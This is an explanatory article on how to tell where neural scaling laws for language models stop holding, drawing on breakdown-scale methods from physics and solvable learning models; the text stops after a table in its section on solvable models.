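# Detecting where neural scaling laws stop holding before extrapolating them

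## What a scaling law is and what it means for one to stop holding

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's error to its size, the amount of its training data, or the compute used to train it. Researchers fit the formula to many small training runs, then use it to predict the result of a run that is too expensive to test first. These predictions have often been accurate, but it is much less clear why the formulas work and how far they extend. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) lists when the laws will break down as an open question. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, warns against taking the word "law" at face value. A scaling law describes a regularity within one family of experiments, in which architecture, data mixture, optimizer and evaluation stay comparable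 from run to run, and nothing guarantees that it holds outside that family.

### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

Most scaling laws concern language models. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and, at each point in the text, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss measures how poor these predictions are. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses the cross-entropy loss in nats, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about e^−2, or 13.5%.

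Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). For each token, making a prediction requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out the adjustments, requires twice as many operations. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. The scale variable is whichever of N, D and C an experimenter increases.

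### Why the line is straight, and why a floor bends it

A power law has the form y = A/x^α, where α is the exponent. Taking logarithms gives log y = log A − α log x, so a power law is a straight line with slope −α on a log-log plot, where equal steps along an axis represent equal multiplications. A tenfold increase in x always divides y by the same factor, 10^α. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law to the loss itself, and in their fit doubling N multiplied the loss by 0.95 whatever the starting value of N. They also noted that this could not continue forever, because the loss has to flatten before it reaches zero.

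Text contains some unpredictability that no model can remove, so most later formulas include a floor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the loss as

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the floor, the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters; A sets its size and α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows. B and β do the same for the extra loss from training on only D tokens. From more than 400 training runs, Hoffmann and colleagues obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. However, the numerical routine that found these constants had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read the data for 240 of the runs off a published figure, repeated the fit and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α =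 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

With a floor in the formula, only the excess loss (the loss minus E) can follow a power law. The total loss bends. The refitted constants show by how much, for a model with unlimited data:

| Parameters | Excess loss | Total loss | Slope of total loss over the preceding tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.796 | 2.613 | |
| 1 billion | 0.357 | 2.174 | −0.080 |
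| 10 billion | 0.160 | 1.978 | −0.041 |
| 100 billion | 0.072 | 1.889 | −0.020 |
| 1 trillion | 0.032 | 1.850 | −0.009 |

The excess loss shrinks by a factor of 2.2 at every step. The slope of the total loss roughly halves each time, even though the formula holds exactly. The last column is an example of a local slope, the slope of a log-log curve over a short range of scale. If a power law is exact, the local slope of the excess loss is constant. A fitted exponent can hide changes in the local slope. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) shows that the slope of a least-squares line is an average of the local slopes across the range of the data, so a fit returns a single number even when the curve bends.

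Researchers estimate the floor along with the other constants instead of observing it directly, so its value depends on the formula they fit. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted two formulas to the same data. The estimated floor was 1.042 when the formula had one power law and 0.106 when it had two. The constants also depend on the dataset. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had to refit the five-constant formula for C4, a collection of web text, and got a floor of about 1.87 and a single exponent of 0.353 for both parameters and data.

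### What people use the fit for

The best-known use is choosing how large a model to train. Suppose the compute budget C is fixed. A larger model then means fewer tokens, since D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives a simple condition for the lowest loss:

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

Two models from DeepMind show what this means in practice. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their analysis, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, for about the same compute. With the refitted constants the formula gives

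- Gopher: 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1321 = 2.000
- Chinchilla: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

Gopher's loss from limited data is more than twice its loss from limited size, so the model was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Chinchilla nearly satisfies the condition. For its budget of about 5.9 × 10^23 operations, the exact optimum is 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that this ratio hardly changes with the budget because α and β are almost equal, which leads to the common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. The rule only minimizes training loss for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on far more tokens because it is cheaper to run.

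Developers also use a fit to forecast the loss of a planned run. The fit window is the range of scales that the fitted runs cover, and the extrapolation factor is the target scale divided by the largest scale in the window. In one of their three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues compared models at budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations and then projected the best model size for Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23, an extrapolation factor of about 190. Developers can use the forecast to decide whether a run is worth paying for and to check the run against it while it is under way.

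But developers and outsiders mostly want to know what a model will be able to do. Forecasting this usually requires a second curve that converts loss into a score on a downstream task, such as an exam or a set of programming problems given to the model after training.

Mistakes are expensive because, as Hoffmann and colleagues note, a model of the largest size can typically be trained only once. The gap between Gopher and Chinchilla is only 0.026 nats, but by the same formula, a run with the right proportions could have reached Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute. Chinchilla also scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and it cost less to run because it was a quarter of the size. Gopher's proportions were in line with an influential extrapolation from 2020, and several other large models of the time had similar proportions.

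Fitting errors alone can do comparable damage. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published for their formula imply about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas their other two methods and the refit give about 20. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) constructed an artificial dataset on which two fits were both within 1% of the best attainable fitting error. At 300 times the range of the data, the two fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

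### Four ways for a law to fail

No scaling law is exact, so we can say that one has stopped holding only relative to a stated accuracy. The breakdown scale is the scale beyond which the law no longer predicts to that accuracy. The Gopher example suggests that the accuracy may have to be strict, because a 1% error in the loss, about 0.02 nats, is nearly as large as the difference in loss between a badly proportioned model and a well proportioned one.

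A break is a change from one power law to another at some scale. On a log-log plot of excess loss, it looks like two straight segments joined by a sharp or gradual bend. The term refers only to the shape of the curve, whatever the cause. When people say that a scaling law "broke", they may mean any of four events, not all of which involve a break in this sense.

A **regime change** occurs when the formula was right inside the fit window and the recipe stayed the same, but the system began to behave differently at larger scale. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) describes a typical learning curve as a plateau where the model does little better than guessing, then a stretch of power-law improvement, then a second plateau at the floor. An exponent measured in the middle stretch doesn't apply to either plateau. For example, the performance of vision transformers levels off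 at both very low and very high compute, according to the survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025). A formula with a floor can fit the high-compute plateau, but only if the runs in the fit window reach far enough to show where that plateau lies.

A scaling law can also fail because its formula has the **wrong form**. The formula was wrong at every scale, but within the window its error was small enough to pass for noise. The five-constant formula may be an example. It adds the effects of size and data, which assumes that the benefit of more data does not depend on the size of the model. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption by raising the sum of the two terms to a power k, so that L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E. They fitted both versions to a grid of small runs. On held-out runs inside the grid,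 the additive formula missed by 0.81% on average, an error few people would have questioned. On three runs beyond the grid in both size and data, at roughly ten times its largest compute, the additive formula missed by 5.17% and the version with k by 0.70%. On a second, larger collection of runs, though, the advantage of the version with k almost vanished at the far end (2.31% against 2.46%). The additive formula also combined a good fit with a poor forecast on another laboratory's data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that it describes Hoffmann and colleagues' original runs well when fitted to all of them, but predicts the larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute between them and the runs used for fitting grows.

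A scaling law fitted to small runs may not hold for a large run if the recipe changes between them, because the fitted curve then describes a different experiment. The recipe is the set of rules that fix architecture, data, optimizer and hyperparameters (settings the experimenter chooses, such as the learning rate) at every scale. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports that a model with half a billion parameters stopped following a power law once its training data included film genres. The suggested reason is that the extra field made each input about 30% longer, more than so small a model could absorb. If this hypothesis is right, the change in data caused the break from the power law.

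More often the change is unintentional. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters and varied how many hyperparameter settings they tried at each size. They could see no scaling law with 4 settings per size but got an accurate one with 256. Small models were much more sensitive to hyperparameters. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team that tries the same few settings at every size will therefore leave its small models further from their best achievable loss than its large ones, and the slope it measures will partly reflect that difference.

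A large run that comes out worse than forecast looks the same on the plot whether the regime changed, the form was wrong or the recipe shifted. A forecast of skills can fail even if none of these happened and the loss matches the law's prediction, because the second curve, from loss to task score, did not hold. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which as few as 39% of downstream tasks scaled reliably. On some of the others, scores got worse with scale, or fell and then recovered. Some showed an emergent ability, meaning that the score stays near chance in small models and rises steeply beyond some size. Zhao points out that a score with a threshold can jump while the loss declines smoothly, and that a multiple-choice test can reach its ceiling while the loss is still improving.

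## How physicists find the scale where a theory fails

Physicists often work with theories they know are approximate, and they have ways to estimate where such a theory will fail before any experiment reaches that point. Anyone who extrapolates a scaling law would like to do the same. The comparison is only an analogy, because physicists usually have some idea of what their approximation leaves out, whereas nobody has derived the scaling laws of language models from a deeper theory of how networks learn. Still, the methods are worth studying in detail because each needs a particular kind of input, and we can check whether we have that input for scaling laws.

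### Theories that leave things out on purpose

An effective theory describes what is visible at low energy and omits whatever matters only at high energy, typically particles too heavy for low-energy collisions to produce. *How to Renormalize the Schrödinger Equation* (Lepage, 1997) explains that this can work because a wave is insensitive to details much smaller than its wavelength. A theory of long wavelengths (low energies) can therefore replace the true fine structure with something simpler and use a few adjustable constants to account for the remaining influence of what it omits.

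The predictions take the form of a series. Furnstahl, Klco and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying truncation errors in effective field theory*, write a measurable quantity X as

X = X₀ (c₀ + c₁Q + c₂Q² + …), with Q = p/Λ

Here X₀ is the typical size of X, p is the momentum of the particles and Λ is the breakdown scale, where the omitted physics becomes noticeable. Particle physicists give momenta, masses and energies in the same units, MeV or GeV (1 GeV is 1,000 MeV). The coefficients c₀, c₁, c₂ are plain numbers that should be neither very large nor very small. If p is a tenth of Λ, each term is about a tenth of the one before it, and stopping after the Q² term leaves an error of roughly 0.1%. If p equals Λ, all the terms are about the same size, and adding more of them doesn't make the prediction more accurate. The order of a prediction is the highest power of Q it includes.

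When physicists already have the fuller theory, they can calculate Λ. Otherwise they have to infer it from the approximate theory or from how its errors behave.

### When a theory contradicts itself

Fermi's theory of the weak force, which causes radioactive beta decay, is the standard example. In this theory four particles meet at a single point, and one measured constant, G, sets the strength of the interaction. Quigg and Shrock (2009), in *Gedanken Worlds without Higgs*, go through the calculation for a neutrino that hits an electron and turns it into a muon. The theory gives the collision an amplitude, a number whose square determines a probability, and this amplitude grows with the total energy E:

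a = G·E²/(π√2) ≈ (E / 620 GeV)²

The amplitude can't be larger than 1, because the probabilities of all possible outcomes have to add up to 1. Above 620 GeV the formula gives a value larger than 1, so the theory must fail somewhere below that energy.

Fermi's theory fails far below 620 GeV. The weak force acts through the W boson, which has a mass of 80.4 GeV, and Fermi's single point approximates the exchange of a W. The relative error in the amplitude is roughly the square of the ratio of the exchanged momentum to the W's mass, so it reaches 1% at an exchanged momentum of only about 8 GeV. Taking 620 GeV as the breakdown scale would therefore overestimate the W's mass by a factor of nearly 8 and the range of 1% accuracy by a factor of nearly 80.

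The gap exists because low-energy measurements determine G, which depends only on the ratio of the W's mass to the strength g with which it interacts. A heavy particle with strong interactions and a light one with weak interactions would both lead to a contradiction at 620 GeV. The W's mass is about 0.2g times the energy of the contradiction, and g is about 0.65.

The energy at which the contradiction appears also depends on how strictly one states the limit. Quigg and Shrock use the most lenient version; a stricter one, which caps part of the amplitude at ½, would give about 440 GeV. *Lectures on EW Standard Model* (2017) puts the contradiction at about 300 GeV and treats that as an upper bound on the mass of the W. *Probing New Physics* gives 600 GeV from the argument about probabilities and 300 GeV from the theory's higher-order corrections. All of these numbers are valid upper limits,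 but none is close to the W's actual mass of about 80 GeV. The same reasoning later gave a limit of about 1 TeV (1,000 GeV) for the Higgs boson, unless the weak force became strong near that energy. The Higgs boson, discovered in 2012, has a mass of about 125 GeV.

A contradiction shows that a particular calculation has failed, which may happen at a much lower energy than the one where any omitted particle appears. In *Self-healing of unitarity in effective field theories*, Aydemir, Anber and Donoghue (2012) studied collisions between pions, light particles made of quarks and gluons. The lowest-order amplitude exceeds the limit set by unitarity at 434 MeV, but the quarks and gluons that the pion theory omits become visible only at around 1,500 to 2,000 MeV. When Aydemir and colleagues rearranged the same low-energy series into a form that cannot exceed the limit, it agreed with an analysis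 of the measured scattering up to about 700 MeV. They also varied the number of quark "colours" in the calculation, which is three in nature. The contradiction moved to 354 MeV with two colours and 613 MeV with six, but the scale of the omitted physics did not change. Physicists disagree about how far this kind of repair can go. *Self-healing unitarity is an optical illusion* (2023) finds that it is complete only under conditions that themselves limit the energy.

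So a contradiction gives an upper limit on the scale at which a particular formula breaks down. In Fermi's case the new particle lay below that limit, but in the pion case the new ingredients lay well above it.

### Error plots

A second method estimates Λ by comparing the errors of several orders of the same theory. If a prediction includes terms up to order n, its error is roughly the first term it leaves out, which is proportional to (p/Λ)ⁿ⁺¹. On a log-log plot of error against momentum, this is a straight line with slope n + 1. Each additional order gives a steeper line that lies lower at small momentum. At p = Λ, every power of p/Λ equals 1, so the lines for all orders should meet there.

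Physicists call these Lepage plots. Lepage tested the idea on a system he had invented, so he would know the answer: an atom with the usual electric attraction plus a short-range force that more than doubled the binding energy of the lowest state. He then built an effective theory as if he knew only the electric part. A cutoff removed all detail finer than a distance a, and one or two adjustable constants made up for the missing force. He set these constants from data at two very low energies and checked the predictions at higher ones. Each extra constant made the error line steeper by one power of the energy, as expected from the argument above. Beyond an energy of about 1 (in the atom's own units), the extra constants made little difference.

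He made a separate estimate by varying the cutoff, a. As he reduced a from 10 to 3 to 1, the errors fell at nearly all energies, but below 1 they stopped falling. He concluded that the hidden force had a range of about 1. *A recipe for EFT uncertainty quantification in nuclear physics* (2014) describes both methods, finding where the lines meet and finding the cutoff at which improvement stops, as ways to estimate the breakdown scale.

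Lepage then applied the method to measured collisions between neutrons and protons. These particles attract each other partly by exchanging pions, which have a mass of about 140 MeV. His theory included this exchange, but it stopped improving once the cutoff reached about 300 MeV, below the 500 to 1,000 MeV he had expected. To test whether a small omission could have such an effect, he removed the pions and fitted the constants again. Improvement now stopped at about 150 MeV, close to the pion's mass, even though pion exchange contributes little to the data at most energies. This is good evidence for the method, since it found the scale of an ingredient that Lepage knew was missing. The test didn't establish why the original theory stopped improving at 300 MeV. Lepage suggested the exchange of two pions, and also noted that the size of the proton corresponds to about 240 MeV.

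Other constructed examples give similar results. In *Perturbative Effective Field Theory at Finite Density*, the lines meet close to the mass of the omitted particle. In a toy model from *Nucleon-Nucleon Scattering in Effective Field Theory*, they meet at about 520 MeV, slightly above the expected value.

With real data the plots are harder to read. An error that changes sign passes through zero, which creates a dip in the plot and sometimes a crossing that has no significance. Two of Lepage's own lines cross at an energy of 0.1, a tenth of the energy where his theory stops being useful, and he tells the reader to disregard it. *Bayesian parameter estimation for effective field theories* (2015) points out that measurement noise hides the slope at low momentum, while further omitted terms distort it near the breakdown scale. In the limited range between, the data are often too sparse to confirm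 the slope. A second small quantity in the theory complicates the plots further. *Renormalization schemes and the range of two-nucleon effective field theory* treats a case where that quantity is the pion's mass, and the lines should run parallel at low momentum instead of converging steadily.

### Inferring the scale from the size of the corrections

It is also possible to estimate Λ without comparing the theory with data at high energy at all. The idea is to look at how much the prediction changes from one order to the next. As Furnstahl and colleagues observe, a wrong choice of Λ leads to coefficients of an unnatural size. Suppose that at a momentum of 100 MeV the first correction is 50% of the leading prediction and the second is 25%. Each assumed value of Λ then implies a pair of coefficients:

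| Assumed Λ | Q | c₁ | c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MeV | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 200 MeV | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 400 MeV | 0.25 | 2 | 4 |
| 1,000 MeV | 0.1 | 5 | 25 |

If the coefficients should be close to 1, 200 MeV is the most plausible of these values and 1,000 MeV is hard to believe.

Ekström and Platter (2024), in *Quantifying the breakdown scale of pionless effective field theory*, turned this reasoning into a statistical calculation. The pionless theory describes neutrons and protons with no pions at all, so physicists expect it to fail at momenta near the pion's mass, which Ekström and Platter take as 138 MeV. They calculated the neutron-proton cross section σ (the effective target area that one particle presents to the other) at three successive orders. From the differences they extracted coefficients:

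c_j(k) = [σ⁽ʲ⁾(k) − σ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾(k)] / [σ_ref(k) · Q(k)ʲ]

The superscript gives the order, k is the momentum and σ_ref is the lowest-order prediction. Q is essentially k divided by the unknown breakdown scale, except at very low momentum, where it levels off. The inference is based on six numbers, the values of c₁ and c₂ at momenta of 68.5, 137.0 and 181.2 MeV. Experimental data entered only through the theory's low-energy constants.

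A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, a probability distribution representing one's beliefs before seeing the numbers. Ekström and Platter assumed that the coefficients follow a bell curve centred on zero. They did not fix the curve's variance but gave it about a 67% chance of lying between ⅓ and 3, to express their expectation that the coefficients are of order one. They used a very broad prior for the breakdown scale, from 1/40 to 40 times the pion's mass.

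Their formula penalizes assumed breakdown scales that are too high or too low. If the scale is too high, the coefficients come out implausibly large. If it is too low, they all come out close to zero, which would be an odd coincidence because they are typically of order one. The penalties are unequal, since the probability contributed by each momentum rises as the cube of the assumed scale when the scale is very small and falls as its fifth power when the scale is very large.

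The median estimate was 1.4 pion masses, or 189 MeV, with a 68% interval from 0.96 to 1.69 pion masses. With only the first correction, the median was 1.1 pion masses and the interval was much wider, from 61 to 216 MeV. The two estimates are consistent with each other and with the general expectation that the pion's mass sets the limit.

The estimate depends somewhat on the assumptions. When Ekström and Platter changed the prior to favour smaller coefficients, the median fell to 1.0 pion masses and the 68% interval to 80–179 MeV. A different way of treating very low momenta also gave a median of 1.0, and a flat prior on the breakdown scale between half and twice the pion's mass gave 1.5. These shifts are modest compared with the range of the original prior, which spanned a factor of 1,600. Ekström and Platter also warn against using too many momenta, because predictions at neighbouring momenta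 are strongly correlated and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow.

Ekström and Platter remark that 1.4 could be considered somewhat large. Earlier work ties the convergence of the low-energy expansion to a feature in the mathematical form of pion exchange at half the pion's mass, or 69 MeV. That is below even the 95% interval of 96 to 303 MeV that Ekström and Platter report. The two results need not conflict, because a series can remain useful somewhat beyond the point where it formally stops converging, but the gap suggests that the interval understates the real uncertainty. Ekström and Platter recommend repeating the analysis at higher orders. A related study, *Bayesian analysis of nucleon-nucleon scattering data in pionless effective field theory* (2024), found that the estimated breakdown scale changed with the order of the theory. This surprised the researchers,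 who suspected an effect of the cutoff and extrapolated to the limit where that effect disappears.

Physicists have also used the method to check breakdown scales estimated from error plots. For a theory that includes pions, they had used scales of 400 to 600 MeV, based on a rough reading of these plots. In *Bayesian truncation errors in chiral effective field theory*, Melendez, Wesolowski and Furnstahl (2018) obtained consistent values from the sizes of the corrections, at least for the versions of the theory in which the cutoff didn't distort the pattern of corrections.

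This all depends on the coefficients being of order one. Melendez, Furnstahl and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Correlated Truncation Errors in Effective Field Theory*, say that this has no general proof and must be verified in each application. They also show how chance can mislead, using an artificial example with randomly drawn coefficients in which the third correction was often larger than the second simply because c₂ happened to be small.

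The assumption that a theory's constants have natural sizes has failed in at least one major case, the Standard Model, which is the current theory of particles and forces. Koberinski discusses this case in *The breakdown of effective field theory in particle physics*. If the model's constants had natural sizes, the mass of the Higgs boson would imply new physics at energies that the Large Hadron Collider can already reach, but the collider has found none. The energy of empty space poses the same problem, because it is far smaller than even conservative estimates of the breakdown scale would suggest. Koberinski concludes that the next theory will probably lie outside the effective-theory framework. Others may draw a milder conclusion, but the episode shows that a breakdown estimate can fail even in the best-tested theory in physics when its assumption about coefficients is wrong.

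### Corrections to scaling at critical points

Neural scaling laws look more like a different family of laws in physics. A magnet loses its magnetism at a particular temperature, its critical point, and close to that point many of its properties follow power laws. Physicists study this with the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that can each point up or down. In a simulation at the critical temperature, measured quantities depend on the side length x of the grid as

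y = A·x^−α (1 + B·x^−ω + …)

The term with B is a correction to scaling that fades as the grid grows, at a rate set by a second exponent, ω. For the three-dimensional Ising model, *A Monte Carlo study of surface critical phenomena* (2011) uses ω = 0.832 ± 0.006. If B were 1, the correction would be about 15% at x = 10, 2% at x = 100 and 0.3% at x = 1,000. A pure power law would then be accurate to 1% only for grids with sides longer than about 260. This law fails at the small end of its range and becomes more accurate as the scale grows, unlike an effective theory of particles.

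The correction also leaves a trace in the local slope, which is

α + ωB·x^−ω / (1 + B·x^−ω)

instead of a constant α. This leads to a simple check: discard the smallest systems, fit again and see whether the exponents move. Kaupužs and Melnik (2022), in *Corrections to scaling in the 3D Ising model*, did this with grids up to 3,456 on a side, or about 41 billion tiny magnets. The two main exponents remained stable and agreed with an independent theoretical calculation. The correction exponent did not. It tended to fall below the accepted value of about 0.83 as the smallest grids dropped out, which fits with other estimates of 0.70 and 0.75. Kaupužs and Melnik couldn't tell whether ω is really smaller than people thought or whether the drift is a temporary effect that would vanish on still larger grids. So even with a well-understood model and enormous simulations, the leading exponent can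 be secure while the rate at which the law becomes accurate is still uncertain.

The real series has infinitely many corrections, but a fit can include only a few. According to *A Monte Carlo study of surface critical phenomena*, omitting the rest often causes an error in the exponent larger than the statistical error. The paper estimates this error by fitting the same data with zero, one and two corrections and measuring the spread of the answers. An older analysis, *Scaling corrections*, criticizes some researchers for adjusting their model until the leading correction seemed to vanish and then analysing the data as if it were exactly zero. This makes the error bars much smaller only because it ignores the uncertainty about whether the correction really is zero.

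### What carries over to neural networks

Some researchers have explicitly connected these ideas to neural networks. Zhang, in *Neural Networks, Scaling Laws and Effective Field Theories*, uses effective-theory techniques to solve a simple learning model, which is a different task from locating a breakdown scale. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that current language models form a universality class, a term from the study of critical points for systems that share the same exponents despite differing in their details. In their account, generic mechanisms fix the exponents for training time, width and depth, while the coefficients depend on data and architecture. *Is AI Physical*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes benefits of holding AI research to the standards of physics, but cautions that researchers do not yet understand well which scaling laws are universal.

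The most powerful physics methods for finding a breakdown scale are the hardest to apply to neural scaling laws. Error plots and Bayesian inference both need predictions from at least two successive orders of the same theory and a rule for how quickly the corrections should shrink. Ekström and Platter had three predictions at every momentum and a rule that each order brings another factor of Q. A scaling law usually has only one fitted order. The five-constant formula gives one loss for each combination of N and D, so there is no difference between orders to extract a coefficient from and no second error line to intersect the first.

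Adding a term to the formula would create a second order, but no accepted theory predicts the new term's exponent or size. The term also may not behave like a correction. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, adding a second power law cut the estimated floor by a factor of ten. Because the floor largely determines the formula's predictions at very large scale, the extra term in effect produced a different law.

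The expectation that coefficients are of order one doesn't carry over to scaling laws either, because it assumes a natural unit. We can rewrite the term A/N^α as (N₀/N)^α, which looks like a power of p/Λ, but N₀ is only the size at which the excess loss from limited parameters equals one unit. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues obtained, N₀ is about 52 million parameters if we measure the loss in nats and about 149 million if we measure it in bits. The scale where the law fails can't depend on the unit of loss, so N₀ can't be that scale.

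A neural scaling law is also not known to become exact at either end of its range. An effective theory of particles becomes steadily more accurate as energy approaches zero, so Lepage set his constants from the lowest-energy data he had. The Ising power laws become steadily more accurate as the grid grows, so it makes sense to discard small grids. A neural scaling law can fail at both ends because its power-law region lies between two plateaus. Discarding small runs avoids the failure at the small end but also removes most of the range in which one might detect failure at the large end.

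The formula for corrections to scaling does help explain why the large end is difficult. Corrections that shrink with scale are harmless to an extrapolation once they are small, but those with a negative ω grow and can ruin it. An error in the estimated floor grows in this way. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues and unlimited data, a floor that is wrong by 0.02 nats shifts the excess loss by about 6% at 1 billion parameters and by about 62% at 1 trillion. If a fitted law is off by 1% at the edge of the fit window and the deviation grows as the square root of the scale, it reaches 10% at an extrapolation factor of 100. If it grows as the tenth root, it reaches 10% at a factor of 10 billion. The growth rate matters far more than the size of the deviation, and it is hard to measure while the deviation is small enough to be mistaken for noise.

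Some of the physics, such as the argument from contradiction, applies to neural scaling laws unchanged. The argument needs only one fitted law and an independent fact that the law must not violate, such as a floor or another fitted law. For example, two of the laws that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020 cross at some larger scale, as do those in *Scaling Laws for Emulation of Stellar Spectra* (2025). As in physics, the argument overestimates the scale where the law breaks down. If the refitted formula with unlimited data is correct, a straight line extended from its slope at 1 billion parameters reaches the floor, where further improvement is impossible, at 23 billion parameters. But the line is already 1% too low at about 3 billion.

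Anyone with a large collection of finished runs can also use Lepage's trick of removing the pions. They leave out a term that is known to matter, fit the reduced formula to the small runs, and check whether a proposed warning sign appears near the scale where the formula goes wrong. If the sign misses a known omission, there is little reason to trust it with an unknown one. They can also fit several formulas and treat their spread as an error, though the spread covers only the formulas that someone thought to try. Ekström and Platter's warning about correlated points applies too, because many measurements from a single training run are not independent tests of a law.

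A theory that ranks the omitted terms would make the stronger methods usable. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) comes closest. It uses the mathematics that physicists apply to critical points to sort terms by whether they grow or shrink with scale, and it derives corrections to scaling laws for an idealized network that learns from another network. If Liu and Gore are right that the exponents are fixed, an experimenter could also hold the exponent at its theoretical value and treat any drift in the measured slope as a correction, instead of adjusting the exponent to fit it.

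## What solvable models say about where power laws end

A solvable model is an artificial learning problem simple enough that theorists can calculate the loss at every scale. We can therefore look past the end of the power law and check whether the losses at smaller scales showed that the end was coming. In some of these models the power law never ends, while in others it ends when one resource outgrows another or, in the most troublesome cases, when there is nothing left to learn.

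### When the features run out

Suppose the data contain M features, meaning independent patterns that help with prediction, and that learning feature number i lowers the loss by i^−(1+α). Each feature is worth a little less than the one before. A model of size N learns the first N features and none of the others, so its loss is the floor plus the importance of everything it has missed:

L(N) = E + Σ i^−(1+α), summed from i = N+1 to M

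Replacing the sum with an integral gives

L(N) ≈ E + (N^−α − M^−α)/α

If M is infinite, the M term vanishes and the excess loss is an exact power law with exponent α. If M is finite, the loss reaches E at N = M and stays there.

Zhao presents a similar calculation as a toy model of why power laws can appear, not as a theorem about real networks. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (2026) proves something close to the assumption that a model learns features strictly in order, for a more demanding task with several layers of structure. The learning algorithm recovers hidden features one at a time, each at a sharp threshold in the amount of data. The total error still falls smoothly because it is the sum of many small steps.

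Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, worked out a fuller version that includes the amount of data. Each data point is a list of M random numbers, the latent features, and the variance of the i-th feature falls as i^−(1+α). The correct answer for each point is a randomly weighted sum of all M features. The learner receives only N random mixtures of these features and fits a linear regression to D examples, with an optional ridge penalty that discourages large weights. The random mixtures stand in for the nonlinear layers of a deep network, which can produce more useful features than the raw input contains.

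As long as N and D are both far below M, the model's loss behaves in the familiar way, falling as a power of N or D until the other becomes the bottleneck and then levelling off. Maloney and colleagues could solve the model exactly only without the ridge penalty. Zhang (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory*, extended the solution to any penalty and showed that swapping N and D leaves the loss unchanged if the answers contain no noise. Zhang's solution keeps M larger than N and D, so it doesn't cover the point where the power law ends.

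Maloney and colleagues went past the end of the power law in simulations by giving the learner more than M mixtures and then increasing the data. With M = 1,000, α = 1 and no noise, the loss followed the usual power law in D and then dropped abruptly to zero at D = M, because M examples are enough to determine M unknown weights exactly. The ridge penalty made almost no difference, since it matters mainly where N and D are about equal.

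When the training answers are noisy and there is no ridge penalty, the part of the loss due to noise spikes at D = M. The best choice of penalty removes the spike. In both cases the loss beyond M falls as 1/D, whatever the exponent was before, although Maloney and colleagues partly adjusted their formula for the case with a penalty by hand to match the simulations. Passing M slowed improvement in their noisy simulation, where α was 2.33, but it speeds improvement up if α is below 1. The fitted exponents for language models are around 0.35, so a language model that behaved like this solvable model would do better than its forecast just after reaching M.

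Maloney and colleagues suggest that a switch to an exponent of 1 at an otherwise unexplained scale could indicate that a system has reached M. They add that the 1/D behaviour requires the noise in different examples to be independent, which may not be true in next-token prediction. Even if it is, the switch happens at M, which is too late for a forecast.

### Whether the end shows in advance

We can use the simple formula to ask what an experimenter would see before reaching M. The local slope of the excess loss is

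α / (1 − (N/M)^α)

For α = 0.3, the local exponent is 0.32 at a ten-thousandth of M, 0.40 at a hundredth and 0.60 at a tenth. Anyone who knew E could see the line steepen long before it ends and use that to calculate M.

But experimenters have to fit E, and the formula can be regrouped as

L(N) = (E − M^−α/α) + N^−α/α

This is exactly a constant plus a power law. The fit therefore returns the right exponent, matches every run up to N = M, and puts the floor too low by M^−α/α. The table shows an example with M = 1 million and α = 0.3. Both loss columns are relative to the true floor.

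| N | Actual loss | Loss predicted by the fit | Local slope if E is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.60 |
| 1 million | 0 | 0 | |
| 10 million | 0 | −0.026 | |
| 100 million | 0 | −0.040 | |

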